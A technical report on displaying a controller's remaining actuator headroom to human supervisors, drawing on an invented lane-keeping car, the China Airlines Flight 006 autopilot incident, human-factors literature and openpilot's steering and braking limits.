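# Showing human supervisors how much action a learned controller has left

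## What an action limit is and why supervisors fail to see it

An automatic controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands for the actuators (the motors, valves, brakes or control surfaces). Autopilots, cruise controls, insulin pumps and chemical plants all depend on one. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the controller's rule by hand. A learned controller, or policy, gets its rule from training, either by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts the rule over many trials to raise a numerical reward, or by imitation of recorded human behaviour. A person, called the operator, usually supervises the learned controller and is responsible for stepping in when it fails. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, someone at a desk in a power-grid control room, or a patient with an insulin pump.

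Actuators have finite strength and speed, so every controller has a limit on what it can do. A controller that reaches its limit generally keeps running. No part breaks and often no warning appears, so the operator finds out when the car drifts out of its lane or the aircraft starts to roll. One remedy is to continuously show the operator how much action the controller has left.

### The control loop and its limits

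In a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane, a camera measures how far the car is from the lane's centre. The controller compares that measurement with the desired value, zero, and computes a command, such as a certain amount of steering to the left. A cap in the code, the strength of the steering motor and the grip of the tyres can each limit how much of the command takes effect. The part that takes effect is the applied action. The car moves, the camera measures again, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

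*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes the same loop from the human side. A person steering by hand is part of the loop, but someone supervising an automatic controller is outside it and can follow the controller's work only through the feedback the equipment provides.

A size limit caps how large the applied action may be. A rate limit caps how fast the action may change, since a steering motor needs time to turn the wheels from one angle to another. The range of action that a controller is able and permitted to apply is its authority. Permission matters as much as ability here, because designers often hold an automatic controller well below what the machine could physically do, so that a fault in the controller cannot do much harm. Several limits usually apply at once, and the tightest one that binds in the present conditions is the effective action limit. Headroom is the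 share of authority still unused:

headroom = 1 − (applied action ÷ effective limit)

When a command exceeds a limit on size or on rate, so that commanding more has no effect, the controller is in saturation.

### A car that runs out of steering

In this invented example, a learned lane-centring controller may produce at most 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration that bends a car's path round a curve. Following a curve of radius *R* at speed *v* requires *v*²/*R*. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a curve of 360 m radius therefore requires 900/360 = 2.5 m/s², which leaves 17 per cent of the limit as headroom. At the same speed, a curve of 250 m radius requires 3.6 m/s², so the controller applies its maximum of 3 m/s², has no headroom left and falls 0.6 m/s² short.

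That shortfall pushes the car towards the outside of the curve by ½ × 0.6 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds. It reaches 0.9 m in about 1.7 seconds, while the car travels about 52 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lane 3.6 m, its outer wheels are now on the line.

Headroom is zero on the 250 m curve, and it would still be zero if the shortfall were 0.01 instead of 0.6. An operator can see from it how near the limit is, but not how far demand has gone past it. Headroom also doesn't convert simply into a safety margin in anything the driver controls. Demand grows with the square of speed, so on the gentler curve a rise from 30 to 32.9 m/s, less than 10 per cent, uses up the whole 17 per cent of headroom. By the same relation, the car could just take the 250 m curve at 27.4 m/s, so it needed to slow down by about 2.6 m/s before it got there.

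A rate limit can cause an excursion even on a curve that is within the size limit. Suppose the controller can change its lateral acceleration by no more than 5 m/s² each second, and the road goes straight into the 360 m curve without the gradual transition that real roads usually have. The curve needs 2.5 m/s² at once, but the controller takes half a second to reach that. By then the car is moving outwards, and the controller has only another 0.5 m/s² with which to stop that movement. The car gets about 0.6 m off centre before it starts to come back, 1.8 seconds into the curve.

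Feedback works because a larger command produces a larger action. If a gust adds 0.3 m/s² to the demand of the 360 m curve, the car begins to drift and the measured error rises. The command rises in response, the applied action increases to 2.8 m/s², and the drift stops. On the 250 m curve, the same gust also raises the error and the command, but the applied action stays at 3 m/s². The extra 0.3 m/s² accelerates the car sideways, and the outer wheels reach the line in 1.4 seconds. The camera, the comparison and the computation still work, but the loop is broken between command and action. As long as the command stays above the limit, the car behaves as if its steering were fixed in place.

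### Why the approach does not show

The controller uses more of its authority as the road's curves tighten. It uses none on the straight, 83 per cent on the 360 m curve and 97 per cent on a 310 m curve. In all three cases it keeps the car in the middle of the lane, as it is meant to. A driver who judges the controller by the car's position therefore can't tell whether it has 100 per cent of its authority left or 3 per cent.

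Better control makes the limit harder to see. A crude controller that needs some error before it acts will let the car drift further outward as the curves tighten, and an attentive driver might notice. A good controller removes this error, so the driver loses the only sign that the controller is nearing its limit.

Flight data from an aircraft accident show the same pattern. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to regain thrust after a routine reduction. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out. The thrust from the other three engines made the aircraft turn and roll to the right. The autopilot could oppose this only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, because it had no control over the rudder, which pilots use to counter an engine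 failure. The autopilot worked by turning the pilots' control wheels, so the flight recorder captured how far it turned them. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduces this record. The headroom figures in the table are calculated from the recorded wheel angle and the autopilot's maximum of 22.9°.

| Local time | Control wheel | Headroom | Bank angle |
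|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | 69% | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 13% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 0% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | 0% | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | near 0% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | autopilot disconnected | – | 64° right |

During the 73 seconds in which headroom fell from 69 per cent to zero, the bank angle hardly changed, and the aircraft's slight bank was away from the dead engine. The heading drifted by about 4° in almost three minutes, which the NTSB judged nearly imperceptible. Sixty-seven seconds after the autopilot ran out of authority, the aircraft was banked well beyond the angle of any normal turn.

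The captain was watching his airspeed fall, and he disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. Within three or four seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the correction that had been slowing the roll. The aircraft rolled right over and dived, and the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured. The aircraft still had a good deal of control authority when the autopilot had none left. The autopilot could turn the wheel only 22.9°, but the flight recorder showed it at 59° one way and 57° the other during the dive, and the rudder had been available throughout.

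### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

Norman argues that the autopilot in this accident did its ordinary work properly but did not adequately show the crew how hard that work had become. He uses the accident against a view, common in the 1980s and still common now, that there should be less automation because it takes people out of the loop, lets their skills decay and so leaves them helpless when it fails. He accepts most of this diagnosis but sees the cause as inadequate feedback.

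The NTSB found that the captain knew about the engine all along and that the crew had more than enough time, since they did not lose control until over three minutes after the engine lost thrust. Norman's account therefore needs correcting where it lists the crew among those unaware of a developing problem and says they had no time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit. The corrected case is more useful to a designer because it shows that a crew can know about a fault without knowing how much of its available control the autopilot is using to compensate.

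The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The board had grounds for this finding, because the captain followed none of the Boeing training manual's procedure for losing an engine on autopilot, which was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot, retrim and re-engage it. In this report's terms, the procedure uses the wheel as a headroom gauge and the rudder to restore headroom. But the board also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that the captain's regular instrument scan did not include the wheel, which was the only thing in the cockpit besides the airspeed indicator that showed the situation getting worse. It made no recommendation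 about displays.

Norman's second autopilot case suggests that other crews would miss the same cue the first captain missed. In a report filed with NASA in 1987, the captain of a three-engined airliner describes a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. His second officer, who looked after the fuel, noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin window, and only then noticed that the control wheel "was cocked to the right". When the first officer took the autopilot off, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, the tanks were some 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating for the difference. All three crew members had sat within sight of the wheel, but none of them remarked on it until after a fuel gauge had shown the loss.

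Norman later took part in a rerun of this incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the turned wheel again, though he had read the incident report. One informal session proves little on its own, but it weakens the idea that a warning in training would be enough.

Norman adds a case without automation to show that the pattern does not depend on it. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise it, because this captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered callouts, so his silence seemed normal. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

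Norman then asks the reader to imagine that the captain of Flight 006 had handed the controls to his first officer instead of to an autopilot. Well before reaching the limit, the first officer would probably have remarked that he was correcting more and more and wondered why. This thought experiment is persuasive, but it assumes a rather good colleague, as the Cape Cod crash shows. Together, the cases establish that silent compensation happens and how it works, but they don't measure how often it happens or compare crews with and without better feedback.

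Norman argues that designers leave out feedback because the equipment works well without it. A designer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level can do so without making it report how much effort that takes. He also concedes that good feedback is difficult to build. The technology of 1989 could not produce equipment that noticed any anomaly and mentioned it as tactfully as a colleague would. But he says a competent programmer could easily write a monitor for one particular quantity, such as growing control-wheel compensation. Headroom is also a single quantity, and computing it takes one division once the effective limit is known.

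### What the operator is there for

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written mainly with industrial plants in mind, describes a further problem for the operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, above all the abnormal situations. A controller reaching the limit of its authority is one of these situations. Because the process is by then behaving unusually, the person who takes over ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But long spells of watching leave the operator out of practice, and the takeover suddenly requires them to do everything at once.

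Supervisors also have little time. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. The crew of Flight 006 had 67 seconds between saturation and a 64° bank, and the driver of the invented car has less than two seconds.

She also saw that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it, so that the trend stays hidden until it is beyond control. She therefore concluded that automatic systems should monitor their variables for unusual movement and should fail obviously. She rejected graceful degradation, the human ability to get worse gradually, as a model for machines because it makes failure harder to spot. Saturation is even worse for the operator, because performance does not degrade at all while headroom lasts and then degrades quickly.

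Bainbridge and Norman disagree about displays. Norman wants continual feedback, but Bainbridge points out that nobody will keep watching a screen that almost never changes. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on such a source for more than about half an hour, and she wants alarms used instead. The turned wheel partly supports her view, because it continuously displays the autopilot's effort directly in front of both pilots, yet it failed to alert pilots in the air and again in the simulator.

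*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) helps explain the failure by distinguishing the availability of data, which means only that they are present somewhere, from their observability, which depends on the mental work needed to get meaning from them. The test of observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for. The wheel angle was available, but to understand it a pilot had to look at the wheel for no particular reason, remember where it had been a minute earlier and know that the autopilot's share ended near 22°. Woods and Sarter's studies of airline crews found that pilots generally discovered a misunderstanding with the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays of what the automation was doing. When a controller is near saturation, that cue comes too late, because the aircraft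 behaves normally until the controller has no authority left.

### Decompensation and "going sour"

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call this sequence decompensation, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt while disturbances continue to grow. At first, automatic responses compensate for the disturbance, and little seems to happen from outside. When the capacity runs out, the accumulated disturbance takes effect all at once. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes the end of the sequence as a sudden collapse in performance. Both works discuss much larger systems than a steering loop, such as fire services and crisis management. The loop is a small and unusually clean example because its capacity to respond is a measurable number.

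When a system decompensates under an inattentive or misinformed supervisor, the result can be what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident, a category that grew out of studies of operating-room incidents. It starts with a seemingly minor event from which recovery is possible. A series of misjudgements and omissions by people and machines together then makes the situation dangerous. Flight 006 fits this pattern closely. The airline's manual did not class the loss of one engine in cruise as an emergency, and on two earlier flights that month crews had dealt with a loss of thrust in the same engine and flown on. Woods and Sarter mention icing, which led to the loss of Comair Flight 3272 in 1997, as another trigger of silent compensation.

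The category is loosely defined. One of the tests that Woods and Sarter propose is whether reviewers, looking back, say that all the necessary data were there and wonder why nobody put them together. Reviewers say that after a great many accidents. The category is useful to a designer because it warns about hindsight. A reviewer can truthfully say that the wheel was right in front of the captain, but that doesn't help anyone build a cockpit in which the next captain will notice.

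*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes a different danger that is easily confused with this one. It concerns automation that acts correctly for the world its internal model describes, but that model is wrong, and the automation has the authority to do harm and gives little sign of what it is doing. The best-known examples are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The autopilot of Flight 006, by contrast, turned the wheel the correct way but lacked the authority to turn it far enough. In both cases the automation gives little sign of what it is doing, which is the part of the problem that a display can address. The two dangers can also occur together. If a controller computes its next command on the assumption that the last one took full effect, then once it saturates it has a false model of its own actuators.

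### What changes when the controller is learned

The accidents and cockpit studies above concern controllers whose rules engineers wrote down. In seminar slides, Woods (2025) extends the warning about strong and wrong automation to AI agents, because more capable software with more authority does more damage when it misbehaves, but this is an argument, not experimental evidence. The case for applying the older evidence to learned controllers rests on mechanism. The arithmetic of the curve depends on the car and the road, not on how the software arrives at its command. Masking should also carry over, perhaps in a stronger form, because an obvious way to train a lane-centring policy is to reward it for staying near the centre, which favours the flat output that hides the effort.

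A hand-written controller has a control law, a formula such as "steering equals a constant times the error", followed by a line of code that clips the result. Anyone who can read it can work out how the command will grow as a curve tightens and where it will stop growing. A neural network has thousands or millions of numerical weights instead of a formula, so an engineer has to run it to see how the command responds to a tighter curve.

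The limit may be hard to find. Many reinforcement-learning policies end in a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The software then scales the result into physical units. In the invented car, such a policy might produce a command of 2.99 on the 250 m curve. The command never exceeds 3, so a monitor that looks for commands above the limit reports nothing while the car slides towards the line.

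Training can impose an undocumented limit. If the reward penalises harsh steering, the policy may seldom exceed 2.5 m/s², although the code and the motor would allow 3. A team that computes headroom from the 3 m/s² in the code will then show the driver 17 per cent in reserve when the policy has in effect reached its limit. A policy that was never trained on a 250 m curve in simulation may also respond to a real one in ways that its behaviour on gentle curves gave no reason to expect. The policy's commands then pass through the safety filter (a separate component that changes or replaces commands it classifies as unsafe), the steering motor and the tyres, each of which has its own limit and is quite possibly the responsibility of a different team or supplier.

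## Finding the limit that actually binds

Computing headroom requires the effective limit, which probably isn't in any single data sheet. A team can find it by tracing one command from the network's output to the road and listing everything that can shrink, delay or replace that command. The team then has to convert all the limits to the same physical unit. For example, a steering motor's firmware may use its own units for torque, which can't be compared with a tyre's grip until both are in metres per second squared.

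### The limits in series

The first limit is often the squashing function at the end of the network, which turns the last layer's raw value *z* into a command, *u*max × tanh(*z*). Here *u*max is the largest command allowed, 3 m/s² in the invented lane-centring car. A raw value of 1 gives 2.28 m/s², 2 gives 2.89 and 4 gives 2.998, so raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11 m/s². The raw value can keep rising with demand after the command has levelled off, so both belong in the log. However, the raw value isn't an acceleration and doesn't show how much more steering the curve needs.

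A clip leaves commands within the limit unchanged and reduces larger ones to the limit. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data*, write the rule as sign(*v*) × min(|*v*|, *ū*), for a command *v* and a limit *ū*. With a limit of 3, a command of 3.6 becomes 3, and only a recording made before the clip shows the lost 0.6.

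A rate limiter compares each new command with the last action and changes the action by at most a fixed step. If the loop runs 100 times a second and the step is 0.05 m/s², the action can change by up to 5 m/s² each second. The effective limit depends on how soon the car needs the action. A car now applying 1 m/s² can reach at most 2 m/s² in the next 0.2 seconds, even if the size limit is higher.

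A safety filter makes the limit depend on the situation. Suppose a filter rejects any command that would bring the car within 30 cm of a lane line before the driver could react. In the middle of the lane, it allows the full 3 m/s² in either direction. Near the left line, it may allow only 0.5 m/s² to the left but still 3 m/s² to the right, so a single headroom figure can't describe both limits.

The next limits are in the hardware. The steering motor's firmware often has its own torque caps, which may vary with speed or temperature. The motor also has a maximum torque, which falls as it wears or when its supply voltage drops. The last limit is the tyres, which can't produce much more lateral acceleration than the road surface's friction coefficient times gravity (9.81 m/s²).

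### Which limit is tightest

Suppose the invented car's software also limits the front wheel angle to 2°, and its steering motor, when cool, can produce up to 4 m/s² of lateral acceleration. For a small wheel angle δ, in radians, and a wheelbase *L*, the lateral acceleration is roughly *v*²δ/*L*. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, the 2° cap allows 1.3 m/s² at 10 m/s and 11.6 m/s² at 30 m/s. The limits in the table are all in m/s² and are based on assumed friction coefficients of 0.9 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for packed snow.

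| Condition | Software cap | Angle cap | Motor | Tyres | Effective limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 1.3 (angle) |
| 30 m/s, dry | 3.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 (software) |
| 30 m/s, dry, car 25% heavier | 3.0 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 3.0 (software) |
| 30 m/s, dry, hot motor at half torque | 3.0 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 2.0 (motor) |
| 30 m/s, dry, heavier car and hot motor | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 1.6 (motor) |
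| 30 m/s, packed snow | 3.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 (tyres) |

The software cap is the limit most likely to appear in a specification, but it binds in only two of the six rows. With a hot motor, a display that still divides by the cap of 3 m/s² shows 33 per cent headroom when the controller has none left. The car then cannot take the 360 m curve, which needs 2.5 m/s² at this speed.

The row for the heavier car shows that extra weight alone does not change the limit, because the cool motor could deliver more force than the software would use. Once the motor is hot, the same weight lowers the limit by another 0.4 m/s². Tests that change only one condition at a time would therefore miss this effect.

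### A real chain: openpilot

openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. Owners fit comma's device to an ordinary car, and the software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It makes a useful example because its code is public and a trained network does the driving. According to the release notes *openpilot 0.11*, the driving policy is a small network that comma trained entirely inside a learned simulator, and version 0.10 had already dropped the hand-written planner. An outside summary, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates version 0.10 to August 2025 and version 0.11 to March 2026.

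On most cars the software steers by torque. According to the documentation of comma's steering dataset, *commaSteeringControl* (2023), the planner requests a lateral acceleration, and the software converts it into a torque between −1 and 1, applies a rate limit and sends the result to the car's electric power steering. The power steering on many cars then processes and smooths the command again. Some models behave very differently depending on their power steering firmware, though comma describes this as uncommon.

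openpilot's settings for Toyota cars put numbers on part of this chain. The figures below come from a version whose list of cars runs to the 2024 model year. comma's current safety and limitations pages don't repeat them, so anyone who needs them for a particular car should check the code which that car runs.

| Limit in the Toyota settings | Value | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | 1,500 units | full scale |
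| Increase in torque | 15 units per step | 1.0 s from zero to full |
| Decrease in torque | 25 units per step | 0.6 s from full to zero |
| Gap between commanded and measured motor torque | 350 units | command stays close to what the motor delivers |
| Acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | the safety limit would allow 2.0 |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | 129 m to stop from 30 m/s |

According to a comment beside the value for decreasing torque, a RAV4's power steering reports a fault at about 45 units per step, while a Prius seems to tolerate 50. The limit is in another company's firmware, and comma's engineers evidently found it by trial and error.

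The command can't exceed the motor's output by more than 350 units, so if a weak motor delivers only 800, the command can't go above 1,150. A gauge that divides the command by 1,500 would then show 23 per cent in reserve even though the motor is already at its limit.

A separate microcontroller board called the panda sits between the driving software and the car. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an explanation on comma's blog, describes how safety code on this board determines whether control messages may go to the car, with the car's own protections as a further safeguard. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the checks are comparisons with thresholds. When a command is just past the limit, a clip still delivers the maximum, whereas a gate of this kind withholds the message. A team therefore has to keep the software's cap at or inside the gate's threshold, as comma does with acceleration.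 Otherwise, a slightly excessive command could produce no action where the operator expects full action.

comma's current page on the subject, *Safety*, states the steering limit in terms of what a driver can catch. Following the standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, 0.9 seconds of maximum steering should move the car 1 m sideways. If full steering took effect instantly, that would be a lateral acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². Real steering builds up gradually, so the peak would have to be higher, and the figure alone doesn't show by how much.

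The car may be limited to much less than that. opendbc-site, an independent website, publishes a maximum lateral acceleration for each supported model, and its *Toyota RAV4 2022* page gives about 1.93 m/s². At that value the car would need at least 1.02 seconds to move 1 m sideways, so a limit tighter than the safety standard binds. Two Hondas have much lower figures, about 0.90 m/s² in *Honda Odyssey 2021-26* and about 0.40 m/s² in *Honda Civic Hatchback 2019-21*.

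| Car | Maximum lateral acceleration | Tightest curve at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Invented car | 3.0 m/s² | 300 m |
| Toyota RAV4 2022 | 1.93 m/s² | 466 m |
| Honda Odyssey 2021–26 | 0.90 m/s² | 1,000 m |
| Honda Civic Hatchback 2019–21 | 0.40 m/s² | 2,250 m |

The model pages don't say when or how these figures were measured, though the site's operator explained in opendbc-site's *CSV Download* (2026), a thread on its feedback board, that the data came from comma. If the numbers are the largest accelerations recorded in ordinary driving, a low one may only mean that nobody drove that model round a tight bend. The ranking does have some support, since opendbc-site's *Honda Civic 2016-18* warns that the related car may not manage tight turns on its own. If the figures are even roughly right, the same driving software has nearly five times as much steering available in one car as in another.

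Some limits are on how long the controller can act. The *Introduction* from MoreTorque, a community project, describes Mazda models that stop openpilot from steering continuously for more than a few seconds. On such a car, the controller could have most of its torque in reserve but only one second left to use it.

Braking has a rate limit as well as a size limit. In batpilot, a fork (modified copy) of the open-source software openpilot, the rate limit depends on speed. Its documentation, *Hyundai Longitudinal Tuning*, cites ISO 15622 and allows braking to build up by 5 m/s² each second below 5 m/s and by 2.5 m/s² each second above 20 m/s. Combined with the Toyota cap of 3.5 m/s², the higher-speed limit means the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum, and the stop from 30 m/s takes 149 m instead of 129 m. The formula for speeds in between starts at about 3.4 instead of 5, so the limit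 falls by about a third as the car passes 5 m/s. Drawing a straight line between the two end values would therefore give the wrong limit at low speed.

Software updates also change these limits. Older settings controlled the 2023–24 RAV4's steering by angle, with limits in degrees, but *openpilot 0.11* reports moving RAV4s to torque control. Another fork, FrogPilot (2025), raised the steering limit for one group of Subarus from 1,000 to 1,600. A gauge still set to 1,000 on one of those cars would read zero while more than a third of the new range remained. Any record of a limit therefore needs to include the software version and the power steering's firmware version.

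### Limits that come from training

A team can list every cap in the chain and still miss the one that binds, because the policy may never use part of the range it has. comma's simulator for earlier versions of openpilot could reproduce only small changes in speed, which made it hard to show the model examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed. *openpilot 0.11* acknowledges that, as a result, those models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway. Nobody could have predicted this from the limits on throttle and brakes. comma's engineers tested for it by starting the simulation on an empty highway at several speeds and watching what speed the model settled at.

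Imitation can also teach a policy a limit. People accept less lateral acceleration in curves the faster they drive, and a policy that copies them faithfully will probably do the same. The steering-angle cap in the invented car instead allows more lateral acceleration as speed rises.

Demonstrations can also lead a policy to command more than the actuators can deliver. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, point out that robot motions learned from demonstrations reflect actuator limits only implicitly, "if at all". Trakas and colleagues add that many recordings contain only the motion, without the commands or forces behind it. For example, a film of a skilled driver taking a bend shows the car's path but not whether a weaker steering motor could follow it.

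A policy trained without the limit has no representation of the clip that engineers add later. It learned that a command of 3.6 m/s² produces 3.6, but on the road that command produces 3. The car then drifts into positions that may have been rare in training. A policy with a memory of recent seconds may respond to the mismatch as if it were wind or a slow steering motor, because those are the disturbances it was trained on. During training, comma adds noise to lag, lateral acceleration and steering, among other things. *openpilot 0.11* does not list a cap on steering torque among them, though the policy may still have been trained with one.

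Putting the clip into the simulator removes this mismatch, but every command above the limit then has the same effect. Unless the reward penalises large commands, training does not favour 3.6 over 36, and the excess over the limit no longer measures how much more action the situation needs. To tell the operator how far demand exceeds the limit, a designer has to calculate it from the road and the speed.

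### Measuring where command and action part

Engineers can find all these limits, including the undocumented ones, by logging the command and the applied action together and raising the demand until the two differ. *commaSteeringControl* is a good model for such a log. It covers about 12,500 hours of driving in hundreds of car models, and each record holds the requested lateral acceleration, the torque before and after the rate limiter, and the acceleration the car achieved, all on the same clock. A gap between the two torque values comes from the rate limiter. If the torque passes the limiter unchanged but the acceleration falls short of the request, the cause is the power steering, the tyres or the road. A log for a learned controller should also include the network's raw output and, where the car reports it, the motor's torque.

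Several things can look like a limit in the data, so an engineer has to remove them first. The driver may be holding the wheel, which the comma log records. The road may tilt. A slope of 3° towards the outside of the curve pulls the car outwards with about 0.5 m/s², and the steering has to overcome that before it can bend the car's path. The most common cause is delay. If a car responds perfectly but 0.12 seconds late, the figure opendbc-site lists for the RAV4, a command that swings between +1 and −1 m/s² and back every two seconds will differ from the response by up to 0.37 m/s², although nothing has saturated. Delay also varies from car to car. Comma began using a live estimate of it in *openpilot 0.10*, after the previous release had learned the estimate without acting on it. An analysis should use such an estimate to align the command and response before comparing them.

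In 2026 comma added a scripted steering test to openpilot that partly identifies which limit binds. On a straight, level road at 20 and 30 mph, the software commands lateral acceleration in steps of 0.5 m/s² to each side and then in a smooth wave of 1 m/s², repeating each manoeuvre three times. The wave changes by up to 3.1 m/s² each second. A Tesla Model Y followed it closely at 30 mph, while on a Kia EV6 the steering's rate limit held the response back. The test can expose slow steering, but it never commands more than 1 m/s², so it won't find the size limit of a car that can reach 1.93 m/s². Results at 20 and 30 mph also reveal little about steering at motorway speeds.

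To find the size limit, a test driver on a closed track raises the demand in small steps, perhaps 0.25 m/s² at a time, until the action stops increasing with it. The level the action has reached is the effective limit for those conditions. It helps to run the sweep twice, once with scripted commands that bypass the policy and once with the policy driving round tighter and tighter curves. If the car reaches 3 m/s² under the script but never passes 2.5 under the policy, the policy is setting the limit, so a stronger motor won't raise it.

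Both sweeps then need repeating across speeds, loads, temperatures, road surfaces and stages of wear, including some bad combinations of these. *Limitations*, comma's current page for drivers, is a reasonable starting list of conditions. It covers slippery and banked roads, strong crosswinds, trailers and extreme temperatures, and it says that openpilot has limited steering torque in sharp curves and limited braking, without giving values. Where a sweep would be too dangerous or expensive, existing driving logs are a partial substitute, but if the action always matched the command in a log, the largest action recorded is only a lower bound on the limit.

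The result should be a range with its conditions attached. For the invented car at 30 m/s on a dry road, the range is 1.6 to 3.0 m/s², lowest with a full load and a hot motor. A gauge that always divides by 1.6 shows no headroom on a 560 m curve, even when a cool, lightly loaded car has 47 per cent left. One that always divides by 3.0 would overstate the headroom on a hot day. A better gauge would use speed, temperature and load to choose the limit, as openpilot now does to a small extent. On cars that steer by angle, the maximum permitted angle can change with speed, so *openpilot 0.11* compares the lateral acceleration achieved with the maximum available to the car.

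A published limit that must hold on every car and every day should be the low end of the range. The carmakers' association OICA applied this reasoning in *Justification for an acceleration greater than 1.0 m/s²*, an undated proposal to the UN body that writes vehicle regulations. The draft rule required systems that make corrective steering movements to have a maximum lateral acceleration of at least 1 m/s². OICA asked to lower that minimum to 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, so that a system could reach it under all conditions.

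### Learned controllers with the limit built in

Several research groups now design the controller with the limit built in. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use the squashing function described above, scaled to the actuator's range, so the network cannot produce a command outside it. They first estimate from recorded data how the system responds, then train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must fall at every moment as the system returns to its target state. A solver then searches for a state where the function does not fall. If there is none, the system will return to the target from anywhere within a certain region.

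Hu and colleagues validate the method with numerical examples, but not on hardware. Their proof covers the controller with its restricted output, so the available authority is enough within the region. An operator would want to know how close the system is to the region's edge. The Lyapunov function could in principle indicate this, since its value rises towards the edge, but someone would still have to turn that value into a display the operator can understand.

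Trakas and colleagues start from recordings of motion alone. Their method learns a funnel, a band around the target that narrows over time and that the error must never leave, and a controller that keeps the error inside it. Classic controllers of this type respond increasingly strongly as the error nears the edge. With a band of width 1 on each side, the feedback signal is about 0.7 when the error is halfway to the edge, 7.7 at 90 per cent and 133 at 99 per cent. The actuator is therefore most likely to reach its limit when the controller most needs control authority. The new method accepts a funnel only after verifying that the controller can hold the error inside it with commands clipped to the actuator's limits.

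The design procedure has two mathematical guarantees, a conservative one based on available authority and a local one that holds near the recorded motions. The procedure lets some recorded values fall outside the funnel so that a few extreme recordings don't distort it. In the illustrated example, roughly a tenth or more of the values may fall outside at a given moment. This is statistically sensible, but the excluded motions could include those that required the most actuator effort.

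Kumar and colleagues leave the learned motion unchanged and put a supervisor beneath it. An ordinary tracking controller follows the learned path, while the supervisor checks whether each command keeps the robot clear of obstacles and able to reach its goal. If a command fails, the supervisor replaces it with one from a set it has already verified, all of which respect the actuator limits. They tested the design in simulation on handwriting motions and on a real robot in changing three-dimensional scenes, and report that the guarantees held there too.

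The guarantee covers whether that robot will arrive safely, but not how much authority remains, which the design makes harder to judge by eye. The supervisor plans the acceleration of the robot's hand, but the motors have limits on torque, and the same torque produces different accelerations as the arm folds and stretches. For the guarantee to cover every posture, a fixed limit on acceleration has to suit the worst one. In a favourable posture, the supervisor may therefore reach its limit while the motors still have plenty of torque left. An operator who saw only motor torque would then overestimate the robot's remaining authority.

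All three methods assume the designer already knows the actuator limit. If the invented car's controller had a proof that assumed a limit of 3 m/s², and overheating reduced the motor's limit to 2 m/s², the proof would no longer apply to the car, even though its mathematics would still be correct.

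## Detecting saturation and oscillation while the system runs

Once a team knows the effective limit, software can check many times a second how close the controller is to it. The software can use the command and the applied action, the same two signals engineers log to find the limit.

### Measuring how close the limit is

The simplest signal is the gap:

gap = command − applied action

For the invented car on the 250 m curve, the gap is 0.6 m/s². Ordinary delay also produces a gap, so the monitor has to distinguish delay from saturation. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, use a simple model in which the actuator moves faster as the gap grows, up to a top speed. It reaches that speed when the gap equals the rate limit multiplied by the actuator's time constant, which measures how quickly it responds to small commands. In their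 example, the time constant is 0.05 seconds and that gap is 2°. At any larger gap the actuator is already at top speed, so this product is a natural threshold for an alarm.

The gap misses a policy whose squashing function keeps every command just inside the limit, as with the command of 2.99 described earlier. Headroom catches that case, but the monitor has to compute it for rate as well as size:

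rate headroom = 1 − (speed of change of the applied action ÷ rate limit)

Brief contact with a limit is often harmless, so the monitor should also record how much of the recent past the controller has spent there:

share of time at the limit = seconds with headroom below 2 per cent ÷ seconds in the window

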